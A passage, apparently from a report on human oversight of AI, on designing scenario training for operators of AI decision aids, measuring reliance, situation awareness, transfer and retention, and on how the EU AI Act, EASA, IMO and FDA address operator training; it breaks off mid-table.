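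Michael Varney, one of the original architects of evidence-based training, argues that many programmes have drifted towards assessment and away from their purpose of helping pilots develop, according to Halldale's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure* (2026). He is well informed but has a commercial interest, since he runs a company that works with airlines and was presenting its alternative.

*Training Challenges in Human–AI Teaming in Aviation* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026) proposes extending evidence-based training to pilots' work with AI, using scenarios in which an AI system behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer. Instructors would assess whether pilots recognise their confusion, say so and act in time, and the debrief would also examine what they did well. This approach suits situations in which even experts disagree, but the paper is conceptual and reports no trial.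 If every scenario were ambiguous, trainees would lose the clear feedback they need to learn when the system is wrong. A programme could begin with cases that have known answers and add ambiguous ones later.

### Realism, errors and surprise

A less realistic simulator can be a better choice than the most realistic one, whose cost may limit how often people practise. Eighteen of the 20 soldiers in the Patriot trial found the scenarios realistic, although they saw only still images. Graves and colleagues conclude that training in decision-making may not require a close copy of the system. But they did not compare their trainer with a more realistic one, and they deliberately left out time pressure. Someone who makes good decisions with still images may be too slow when a missile is seconds away. A desktop exercise needs accurate cues, and the full simulator is most valuable for practising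 timing, physical control and takeovers.

Designers face a similar trade-off over how often to stage errors, because trainees need both frequent errors and long, uneventful sessions. A programme can alternate short sessions containing many errors with longer ones that resemble an ordinary shift and have one error or none. The long sessions are tempting to cut because they use a lot of simulator time and little visibly happens in them.

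Predictable scenarios are cheaper and fairer, because instructors can compare people who faced the same events. But trainees soon recognise them. When Patriot crews did badly, trainers often reran the same scenario or a close variation, and Graves and colleagues saw crews correct their procedure without necessarily understanding why it was right. Designers can keep the skill and scoring points constant while changing the place, timing, distractions and appearance of the error. They can also use a few fixed scenarios only in formal tests.

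### Instructors and AI-generated scenarios

Changing a scenario while it is running takes skill. A specialist team that certified Patriot units could introduce new situations at short notice and respond to what crews said over the radio. But within the units, training was an additional duty, and many trainers had received little or no preparation for it. Instructors who train operators of an AI system need to know the operators' work, how the system fails and how to lead a debrief.

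Software can help instructors find moments worth discussing. Halldale's *AI Makes the Invisible More Visible in Simulator Training* (2026) describes a product in development that monitors a pilot's face, voice and gaze for changes, then takes the instructor to that point in the recording. It does not grade the pilot. This account comes from the developer and includes no evidence that debriefs improve. The measurements cannot establish why a pilot's behaviour changed, so the instructor still has to ask the pilot.

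Language models can write scenarios quickly. Mraković, Stanovčić and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot Research of AI-Generated Scenarios in Nautical Simulator Training Using ChatGPT Plus*, asked three people to produce one each with GPT-4o, for a ship taking a harbour pilot on board. Five experienced maritime instructors rated the results without knowing who had created them:

| Creator | Average expert rating (out of 10) | ChatGPT's own rating |
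|---|---|---|
| Nautical student with simulator experience | 9.27 | 8.67 |
| Ship's master with 14 years at sea | 8.53 | 7.67 |
| Maritime educator without seafaring experience | 8.80 | 9.67 |

The ratings were high, but the experts found problems that would matter in a simulator. One considered a tidal current of 4 knots in the Dover Strait too strong for the exercise. Another thought one area had too many ships. A third noticed that nobody had the role of pilot, and others wanted clearer scoring criteria. The master had deliberately left out details that seemed obvious, which may explain the lower rating. The study cannot show how expertise affects quality because it had only one scenario from each person. Nobody ran the scenarios in a simulator.

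ChatGPT rated the educator's scenario highest, while the experts preferred the student's. Designers should therefore not rely on a language model alone to evaluate what it has written. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a model asked how a particular conflict-resolution aid might fail can still produce a plausible error that the aid never makes. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the model documented errors, asking it to vary only the circumstances, and having an operator test every version.

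### Refreshers and updates

Research offers little guidance on how often operators should repeat this training, since the Berlin experiments tested people no more than a week after training. An employer could test different groups with a short, unfamiliar exercise after one, three and six months, then schedule refreshers before performance usually declines. Regulators may set a minimum frequency, but a rare and dangerous task may need more practice than the rules require.

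A software update can also make a scenario obsolete. Suppose a new version of the air traffic aid receives closures immediately. The scenario above would then teach controllers to look for an error that no longer occurs, and might lead them to reject good advice.

Developers and trainers can find such changes before releasing an update by running each scenario's situation through the new version and comparing its advice with the old version's. If the advice is the same, the scenario can stay. If an error has disappeared, they can turn the scenario into a case in which the aid is right. If a new error has appeared, they have to decide whether to delay the update, restrict the aid's use or train operators before it goes live.

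Suppose a library contains 40 scenarios and an update changes the AI's advice in six. Operators could practise those six instead of repeating the whole course. But the update may have introduced errors that the library does not cover, so the team should also test the new version on recent operational cases and look for differences from the old version's advice. Operators need to know which version is running, what has changed and what nobody has tested yet. If the employer cannot train them before the release, it can keep the old version in service or limit the new one to tasks in which its behaviour has not changed.

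## Measuring whether the training works

The soldiers who tried the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer believed that they had improved, but the trial could not show whether they had. It is easy to ask trainees what they thought of a course, and much harder to find out what they will do when an AI system is wrong. In 1959, the management scholar Donald Kirkpatrick distinguished four levels at which an organisation can evaluate training. For the grid operators, they might look like this:

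| Level | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did trainees find the course useful? | A questionnaire on the last day |
| Learning | Can they do what the course taught? | Performance in new simulator exercises |
| Behaviour | Do they do it at work? | Records of whether they check an independent reading before a risky switching action |
| Results | Is the grid safer? | Overloads, near misses and wrong switching actions over several years |

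Results matter most, but serious accidents are too rare to judge a course by. If a control centre has one dangerous switching error every two years and training prevents half of them, it will take well over a decade to distinguish the improvement from luck. Most useful measures therefore assess what operators learn and how they behave.

### Why satisfaction and confidence are weak evidence

Trainees' opinions can reveal that a scenario was unrealistic or that an instructor was hard to follow, but they are a much weaker guide to how people will use an AI system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Self-reports therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. They also didn't show whether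 people followed the advice when it was right.

People can report similar trust in a model but respond differently to its advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a machine-learning model. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the model. When their own first answer was wrong and the model was right, the people who saw these words switched to the model's answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Average trust in the model was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

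Questionnaires about complacency have a similar weakness. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, developed one using responses from 475 people recruited online. Answers to its questions about monitoring were related to how often people said they would check automation in imagined situations. The study did not observe anyone monitoring a real system, so an employer could not use the questionnaire to certify that operators will monitor theirs.

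Operators' confidence is still worth recording if evaluators compare it with performance. An operator who is 90% sure and right 60% of the time is more worrying than an equally accurate colleague who has doubts and asks for help.

### Testing mental models with predictions

A prediction test shows whether an operator's mental model works. The evaluator presents a case and asks the operator what the system will do, whether it will be right and why, before revealing the system's output. The cases must be new, and some should lie close to the limits of a rule, such as a storm just severe enough to make the grid assistant unreliable.

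Scoring needs care when the system is usually right. Suppose that a test contains 40 cases and the assistant is right in 32. An operator who predicts "right" every time scores 80% and has learned nothing about its weaknesses. A trained operator might do as follows:

- The operator predicts success in 28 of the 32 cases where the assistant is right, or 87.5%.
- The operator predicts failure in 5 of the 8 cases where it is wrong, or 62.5%.

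The overall score is 33 out of 40, or 82.5%, which looks barely better than always predicting success. The average of the two percentages is 75%, while someone who always gives the same answer would average 50%. Evaluators should report both percentages and use many more cases than the three in Bowers and colleagues' quiz, so that each percentage is reliable.

Schemmer and colleagues mention earlier research that linked the ability to predict an AI system's behaviour with more appropriate reliance on it. But operators take a prediction test in quiet conditions, with no competing tasks. The Patriot tactical director might have passed such a test and still made the same mistake during an engagement. Evaluators therefore also need to test what operators notice and do while they are busy.

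### Measuring situation awareness

The best-tested measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The evaluator freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks the operator about the situation. The questions cover all three levels of Endsley's definition:

- **Perception:** Which line is carrying the most current?
- **Comprehension:** Which line is closest to its temperature limit?
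- **Projection:** Which line will disconnect first if nobody acts?

The evaluator can add questions about the AI system's current mode, the age of its data and what it will recommend next, then check the answers against the simulator's records.

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined the findings of 14 systematic reviews, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. SAGAT had the strongest evidence. It detected a difference that researchers expected, for example between two levels of expertise, in 85.5% of 152 studies. In the 64 studies that had used it as intended, the figure rose to 94%. The recommended procedure is demanding:

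- Give each person three to five practice runs.
- Freeze each scenario at least two or three times, at random moments, but not in the first three minutes.
- Leave three to six minutes between freezes, and keep each one to two minutes at most.
- Ask about 10 to 15 questions per freeze.
- Report the three levels separately.

These percentages describe how often SAGAT could tell groups or conditions apart, so 94% does not mean that it identifies safe operators 94% of the time. Moens and colleagues add that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from very few reviews, which raises doubts about how independent that evidence is. They also found little evidence on whether the method gives consistent results. The method also depends on the questions asked. An evaluator who never asks how old the assistant's data are will not discover that operators have lost track of this.

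Real-time probes don't require freezing the simulation, as SAGAT does. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the evaluator asks one question at a time while the operator works with the displays visible, and records the answer and the response time. SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies. Operators can look up the answer or postpone the question until they are less busy, so the result partly reflects their workload. Six of 15 studies also found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, while none of 11 studies found this for SAGAT.

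Self-ratings are easy to collect and do not interrupt the work, but they seem to measure confidence and workload more than awareness. The most common one, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), did not correlate significantly with probe scores in most studies. People may also rate their awareness highly because the exercise ended well or because they don't know they missed a fault.

Other measures help with narrower questions. Eye tracking can show whether an operator looked at a reading, but not whether they took it in. Trained observers can rate how well a team shares information. But with several of the healthcare rating tools that Moens and colleagues reviewed, observers agreed less about situation awareness than about other skills, probably because nobody can see it directly.

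Freezing the simulation to ask operators questions may change what they attend to. Operators who are asked about line temperatures, for example, may watch them more closely afterward. Evaluators should therefore use a separate session to test whether operators notice a silent fault.

### Measuring reliance

Many studies measure reliance by how often people agree with an AI system. This measure cannot show whether the system influenced them, because they may have reached the same answer without it. It also does not distinguish following good advice from following bad advice.

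Schemmer and colleagues solve this by recording a person's judgement before and after the advice. They then look only at cases where the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is right:

*relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice*

*relative self-reliance = right judgements kept ÷ all cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice*

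Suppose two grid operators each assess the same 100 cases. Before seeing the assistant's advice, each operator is right in 70 cases, while the assistant is right in 80. The operator and the assistant are both right in 60 cases and give the same wrong answer in 10. Only the assistant is right in 20 cases, and only the operator is right in 10. The operators change their minds only when the assistant disagrees with them.

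| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (of 20) | 14 | 10 |
| Kept a right judgement against wrong advice (of 10) | 9 | 5 |
| Relative AI reliance | 70% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 90% | 50% |
| Final answers that agree with the assistant (of 100) | 85 | 85 |
| Final answers that are right (of 100) | 83 | 75 |

Both operators agree with the assistant 85% of the time, but A makes 17 errors and B makes 25. A and the assistant together make fewer errors than either would alone, which is the standard Schemmer and colleagues propose for appropriate reliance. B would have made fewer errors by always following the assistant. Participants in the hotel review experiment also did not meet this standard, since advice did not make them significantly more accurate than they were alone.

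Evaluators need both ratios because a change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than explanations based on features of the case did. But when the advice was wrong, people who saw examples were less likely to keep a correct judgement than people who saw no explanation.

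A single combined score can hide such problems. It will rise whenever people follow advice more often and most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. The experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

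*Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) applied the ratios to professionals and groups, comparing individual doctors with majority votes. But asking operators for a first judgement may improve their performance, because forming a view before reading the recommendation is the first step of the checking routine described earlier. If operators see the recommendation first at work, the test may overstate how careful they are there.

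An unaided comparison group avoids this problem. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students for 80 minutes to review debt collection cases. Half then worked with an assistant built on a language model, and half without. Over-reliance in this study meant that assisted students followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's errors but still relied on some. With this design, evaluators can estimate over-reliance across a group but can't know what a particular assisted person would have decided alone.

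Neither method covers omission errors, where the system gives no advice. For these, evaluators can stage faults that the system does not announce, then record how many operators notice them and how quickly. They can also measure how often operators check. Merritt and colleagues describe a proposal to define complacency by comparing actual monitoring with an optimal rate, which depends on how quickly a fault does damage and how long the remedy takes. Evaluators can use the simulator's log to count how often an operator waited too long between checks. When the system does give advice, they can similarly use Bahner and colleagues' verification score, the share of necessary readings a person opened.

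### Sensitivity and response bias

An operator can reject more wrong advice just by rejecting more advice overall. Signal detection theory separates the tendency to reject advice from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to cases where a person initially disagrees with an AI system. The hit rate *H* is the share of right advice the person then follows, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong advice they then follow. In the terms above, *H* is relative AI reliance and *F* is one minus relative self-reliance.

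*sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A positive bias means the person tends to reject advice, and a negative bias means they tend to accept it.

Operator A follows 70% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice, which gives a sensitivity of 1.81 and a bias of 0.38. Operator B follows half of each, so both values are 0. Suppose B then takes a course consisting mainly of warnings, and afterwards follows 30% of each. The course has made B more suspicious of all advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Bias has risen to 0.52, sensitivity is still 0, and B now gets 73 cases right instead of 75. Relative self-reliance alone would make the course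 look like a success, because it has risen from 50% to 70%.

Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 judgements from 10 datasets on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own right answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. These figures correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63. People were not very good at telling right advice from wrong, and they rejected too much advice overall, given that the AI systems were right in 77% of cases.

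If sensitivity is low, operators need better knowledge of the system's weaknesses or better independent evidence. If only the bias is wrong, accurate information about how often the system is right may be enough. Schemmer and colleagues point out that some errors follow no learnable pattern. Operators can catch these only with evidence from outside the system, so a low score may reflect a lack of such evidence rather than a poor course.

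*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement can look the same for two systems even when one has changed how much evidence people demand. Expertise did not protect people from this effect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It calculates separately how much they lose by following the AI system too often or too rarely and how much they lose by failing to tell cases apart. Because the framework measures losses by their consequences, an evaluator could count a missed overload as far worse than an unnecessary check.

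Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy falls on the cases that matter most for safety. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. They calculated its results from judgements that people had already made. The procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI system was wrong. An employer who looked only at the average would choose the procedure that let through more of the system's errors.

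*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found little agreement on which measures to use. Sixteen reported accuracy, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust, agreement and switching do not by themselves show that reliance is appropriate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports results more fully, giving agreement, switching, both reliance ratios, and accuracy when the person and the AI initially disagreed.

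Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, about a third simulated the AI system, and few followed people over time. An employer therefore cannot take a pass mark for professional operators from this research, and has to compare trained operators with untrained colleagues on the same cases. The formulas also require each piece of advice to be either right or wrong. A language model's answer may contain both a correct diagnosis and a dangerous instruction, so evaluators should score each part separately.

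### Transfer to real work

Good performance in the training simulator does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. To measure whether the skills transfer, evaluators need a comparison group without the training, because operators also improve through ordinary work. An employer that intends to train everyone can choose at random who goes first and test both groups before the second group starts training.

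The test scenarios must also be new. Changing the place and time tests whether operators recognise a familiar error in a different setting, while changing the error itself tests how far the skill extends to other errors. The pilots who had practised varied engine and rudder failures did better with a new combination of these failures, but no better with false airspeed readings.

Where trainees must reach a fixed standard on the real task, evaluators can calculate how much real practice the simulator saves:

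*transfer effectiveness ratio = (Yc − Yx) ÷ X*

Here *Yc* is the practice an untrained control group needs on the real task, *Yx* is the practice the trained group needs, and *X* is the time the trained group spent in prior training. A ratio of 0.5 means that each hour of training saves half an hour of practice on the real task.

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured this with student pilots at the University of Illinois. The students learned to fly a light aircraft and spent 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours of the course in a basic simulator. The study concerned flying skill, not the supervision of automation.

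| Simulator hours | Students who passed | Average flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved | Transfer effectiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.42 | – | – |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 |

For the group with seven hours, the calculation is (45.42 − 38.62) ÷ 7 = 0.97. This average overstates the benefit of the later hours. The first three hours saved 5.16 flight hours, the next four saved another 1.64, or 0.41 each, and four more after that saved 0.17 each. With instruction, an hour in the simulator cost $16 and an hour in the aircraft $22, so another simulator hour was worth its cost only if it saved at least 0.73 flight hours. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that the saving fell below this level between the fourth and fifth hours.

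The averages include only students who passed, and the pass rate varied between groups, though not significantly. The end of the semester also limited how long slower students could take. Povenmire and Roscoe used earlier flight checks to estimate when each student had reached the required standard. This gave similar averages, but the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

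Equipment may also produce better results just because it is new. In a 1969 experiment with the same type of simulator, 11 hours of simulator training saved 11.0 flight hours, compared with 7.2 by a similar measure in the later study. The difference could be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that instructors had lost their enthusiasm for the simulators, which often broke down. An employer should therefore repeat an evaluation after a course has become routine.

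For grid operators, *Y* could be the number of supervised shifts before an instructor lets them work alone. The ratio would show whether simulator training saves time, but not necessarily whether it makes operators safer. The assistant might make no serious errors during an operator's supervised shifts, so the operator could pass without ever having to overrule it.

### Retention

A test on the last day of a course shows what people can do while it is fresh. To find out what lasts, evaluators have to test them again after weeks or months, with new cases and no revision beforehand. They can express the result as the share of the original gain that remains:

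*share retained = (trained group's later score − untrained group's later score) ÷ (trained group's first score − untrained group's first score)*

Suppose that trained operators catch 80% of staged errors just after the course and untrained operators catch 50%. Three months later, the figures are 70% and 55%. The trained group's advantage has halved, from 30 percentage points to 15. An evaluator who tested only the trained group would have seen a fall of 10 points, from 80% to 70%, and underestimated the loss.

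Taking a test also gives operators practice, particularly if they find out what they missed. Retesting the same people may therefore make the effects of training seem to last longer than they would without the retests. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a different group of trained operators after each interval.

### Why rare errors are hard to measure

A few successful tests are weak evidence of how likely an operator is to miss a dangerous error. If the operator's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching *n* independent errors in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Someone who misses at least 10% of errors therefore has at most a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row. If an operator catches all 29, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 10%. A test with 28 errors would be slightly too short, because the chance would be up to 5.2%, which is above the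 5% threshold.

| Staged errors, all caught | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the operator misses one error, the evaluator needs 46 errors to reach the same conclusion about a 10% rate. Waiting for real errors is rarely practical. If the grid assistant is wrong once in 200 recommendations, collecting 29 errors will take about 5,800 recommendations, or 145 shifts with 40 recommendations each.

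High accuracy can conceal this lack of evidence, as it did with the law students. With the assistant, they were right 98% of the time about whether a case proved that the debtor had agreed to the debt. But every case contained this proof, so we can't tell from that figure whether they would have noticed if it were missing. Six of the 204 reviews involved a gap in the record of who had owned the debt, and students with and without the assistant each caught three. With three caught out of six, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 88%. Worledge and colleagues also caution that the small number of defects limits what can be concluded from their detection rates.

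Staging more errors solves the shortage, but each error that people notice changes how they approach the next one, as the first-failure effect in Bahner and colleagues' experiment showed. Repeated trials with one person are therefore not independent, and the calculation above will be too optimistic. An average over many staged errors would also mostly describe people who already expect them, while at work the first error after months of normal operation may be the one that causes an accident.

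A better approach is to give many operators one staged error each during a long, ordinary session. If 29 operators all catch it, the evaluator can conclude that the average miss rate for similar operators and similar errors is below about 10%. This result does not certify any individual operator, and it does not apply to other kinds of error. Operators must keep the scenario secret from colleagues who have not yet taken the test, or the evaluator must use several equivalent versions.

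Operators in a simulator know that someone is watching and may expect a problem, so the measured rate of missed AI errors is more likely to be too low than too high. Evaluators can reduce this bias by including some sessions with no AI errors and some recommendations that look strange but are sound.

### A minimal evaluation design

An employer with 60 grid operators could evaluate a course as follows:

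1. **Set the standard in advance.** Decide which errors the operators must catch, how quickly, and what miss rate would be acceptable. Also decide what will happen if they do not meet the standard.
2. **Form two groups at random.** Train 30 operators now and 30 after the evaluation. Until they have had the course, keep the second group's use of the assistant within limits that do not depend on it.
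3. **Test the first error.** About a week after the course, put everyone through a two-hour simulated shift with ordinary work and one unannounced fault late in the session. Do this before any other test, so that nobody has a reason to expect an error.
4. **Test predictions and reliance.** On another day, give everyone new cases, including wrong advice and sound advice that looks strange. In one set, ask them to predict what the assistant will do. In another, record their judgements before and after its advice, and report both reliance ratios as well as sensitivity and bias. If the course also teaches situation awareness, add a separate scenario with SAGAT freezes.
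5. **Test again after three months.** Use new scenarios and calculate how much of the advantage remains. Over the same period, compare how often the two groups check independent readings at work.
6. **Compare the groups and act on the result.** People who score the exercises should not know who has taken the course.

With 30 people per group, the evaluation can detect only large effects. If 15 untrained operators miss the unannounced fault and only 5 trained operators do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If 10 trained operators miss it instead of 5, the course may still have helped, but the evaluation cannot show this. Smaller employers could run the same test and pool their results, provided they use the same version of the assistant.

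The employer must also compare the trained group's results with the standard from the first step. A fall from 15 misses to five is a large improvement, but five misses among 30 operators is still one in six. If that rate is too high for the grid to operate safely, the employer should add an independent alarm or restrict what the assistant may do.

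## What regulators require of operator training

An employer that did this evaluation would go far beyond what the European Union's AI Act requires. Regulators of aviation, shipping and medicine have so far issued mostly proposals, guidance and voluntary codes on AI. Older binding rules on training, such as those for airline pilots, still apply, but regulators wrote them with classic automation in mind.

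### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the Act, an organisation that develops an AI system is a "provider", and one that uses the system at work is a "deployer", so the developer of the grid assistant is the provider and the grid company is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in the electricity supply and in many medical devices.

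The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act from 27 July 2026. Three articles bear directly on training:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of staff | February 2025, in its present wording from 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make effective human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
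| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as running the power grid, and the later one covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Articles 14 and 26 have therefore been adopted, but nobody has to follow them yet. They would have applied to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date the amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

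Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. It now requires them to take measures to support that literacy, based on what staff already know and where they will use the system. It also explicitly says that organisations need not guarantee any individual a specific level of literacy. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Legislators argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened small ones.

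A general AI course could probably satisfy Article 4, but the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed that the evidence for such courses is weak.

Article 14 comes closer to describing what operators need. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

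- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state

Scenario-based training can teach most of these abilities. But Article 14 governs design, so a provider must make oversight possible and does not have to check that a particular operator can do it. Its provision on automation bias also requires only awareness, which reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment, though many remained.

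Other articles will require the provider's instructions to include information trainers can use, including how accurate the system is and which known circumstances may affect its accuracy. If the grid assistant's developer knows that it performs poorly in storms, the developer should state this in the instructions. Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to offer deployers training where appropriate. A provider therefore can't substitute training for a feasible design change, which answers part of Hollnagel and Dekker's objection.

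The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers that deploy AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. It does not specify training hours, exercises or a test.

The duty could become more specific in two ways. First, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the human oversight measures, and a provider could include practice with particular errors among these measures. Second, the amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, and these could explain what training is "necessary".

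Some systems will fall outside these duties. An AI tool used solely to optimise performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The grid assistant would probably count as one, because a wrong switching action could injure a repair crew. But if the grid company puts it into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. For other employers, a major update could make Article 26 apply at the same time as operators need to learn how the new version behaves.

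### Aviation

The AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. When the Commission writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Article 26 is not among these requirements, so a duty on airlines to train pilots for a particular AI system would have to come mainly from aviation law. The 2026 amendment moved industrial machinery to a similar arrangement, with new requirements due to apply by August 2028.

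EASA, the European aviation regulator, is developing its rules for AI in two steps. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers human factors as well as technical assurance and ethics, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

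The second proposal matters more for training because it could turn general specifications into duties for particular employers and licence holders. EASA lists aircrew, air traffic controllers and training organisations among those its AI rulemaking will affect. It mentioned the first proposal but not the second when it described its recent work to a conference in September 2026.

EASA also publishes concept papers, which offer guidance and are not binding. They sort AI systems by how much the human user does:

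- **Level 1:** The system assists a person, as a conflict-resolution aid does for a controller.
- **Level 2:** The system makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically, under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** The system operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The 2024 version covered the first two levels. EASA (2026) released a draft of the next version, Proposed Issue 03, in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. Anyone expected to take over such a system would start with even less situational awareness than a pilot in the cockpit.

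In a conference paper, EASA (2026) explains that human oversight means giving people a clear and workable role, including training, responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover. Placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and operators may trust a system too much or too little. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they have addressed training and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

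The question about realism is demanding, because an honest applicant would have to answer no for silent faults that develop too fast for anyone to catch. But the paper suggests these questions for early discussions, and it sets no exercises or pass mark.

In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations call for calibrated trust and for training that preserves core pilot competencies. Both groups represent pilots' professional interests, but Casner and colleagues' findings on navigation without the flight computer support their concern about existing skills.

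### Ships, weapons and medical devices

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. It took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, but is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). MarineLink reported that the draft included a chapter on manning, training and watchkeeping.

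STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, was designed for people who work aboard ships. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* explains that, for now, STCW standards may be considered for people in remote operations centres. This is a stopgap, because someone supervising a ship from shore cannot look out of the window or feel the ship turn, and so lacks some of the evidence that could have exposed the drifting gyrocompass in Chan's experiments. The IMO is separately reviewing STCW, so the standards may change.

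According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, after a period of gathering experience with the voluntary code. Regulators could use that period to compare how well operators with different training handle staged failures before setting any requirements.

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version called for training that lets operators and commanders understand how a system's autonomy functions, and what it can and cannot do, in realistic operational conditions. Such training is specific to the system, and closer to what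 Patriot crews lacked in 2003 than a general course on AI would be. The directive did not prescribe particular exercises.

European hospitals will have duties under Article 26 when they use high-risk AI medical devices. The Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. This power does not cover Article 26.

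The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on manufacturers. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance on what they should submit when they seek permission to sell a device that uses AI. Henry and Forton (2026), who work for a medical device consultancy, report that the draft covers the risks of use, user interface design, validation testing and human factors documentation. Validation testing can show whether typical users operate a device safely, but the results are weak evidence of safe use in a hospital that later trains its staff differently, or not at all. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists human oversight among the concepts that apply throughout an AI device's life.

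### Specific systems, failures and proof

The following table compares the AI Act with EASA's suggested questions. Only Article 4 applies today.

| | Must training be specific to the system? | Must it include failures? | Must its effect be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | No, but it must take the context of use into account | No | No |
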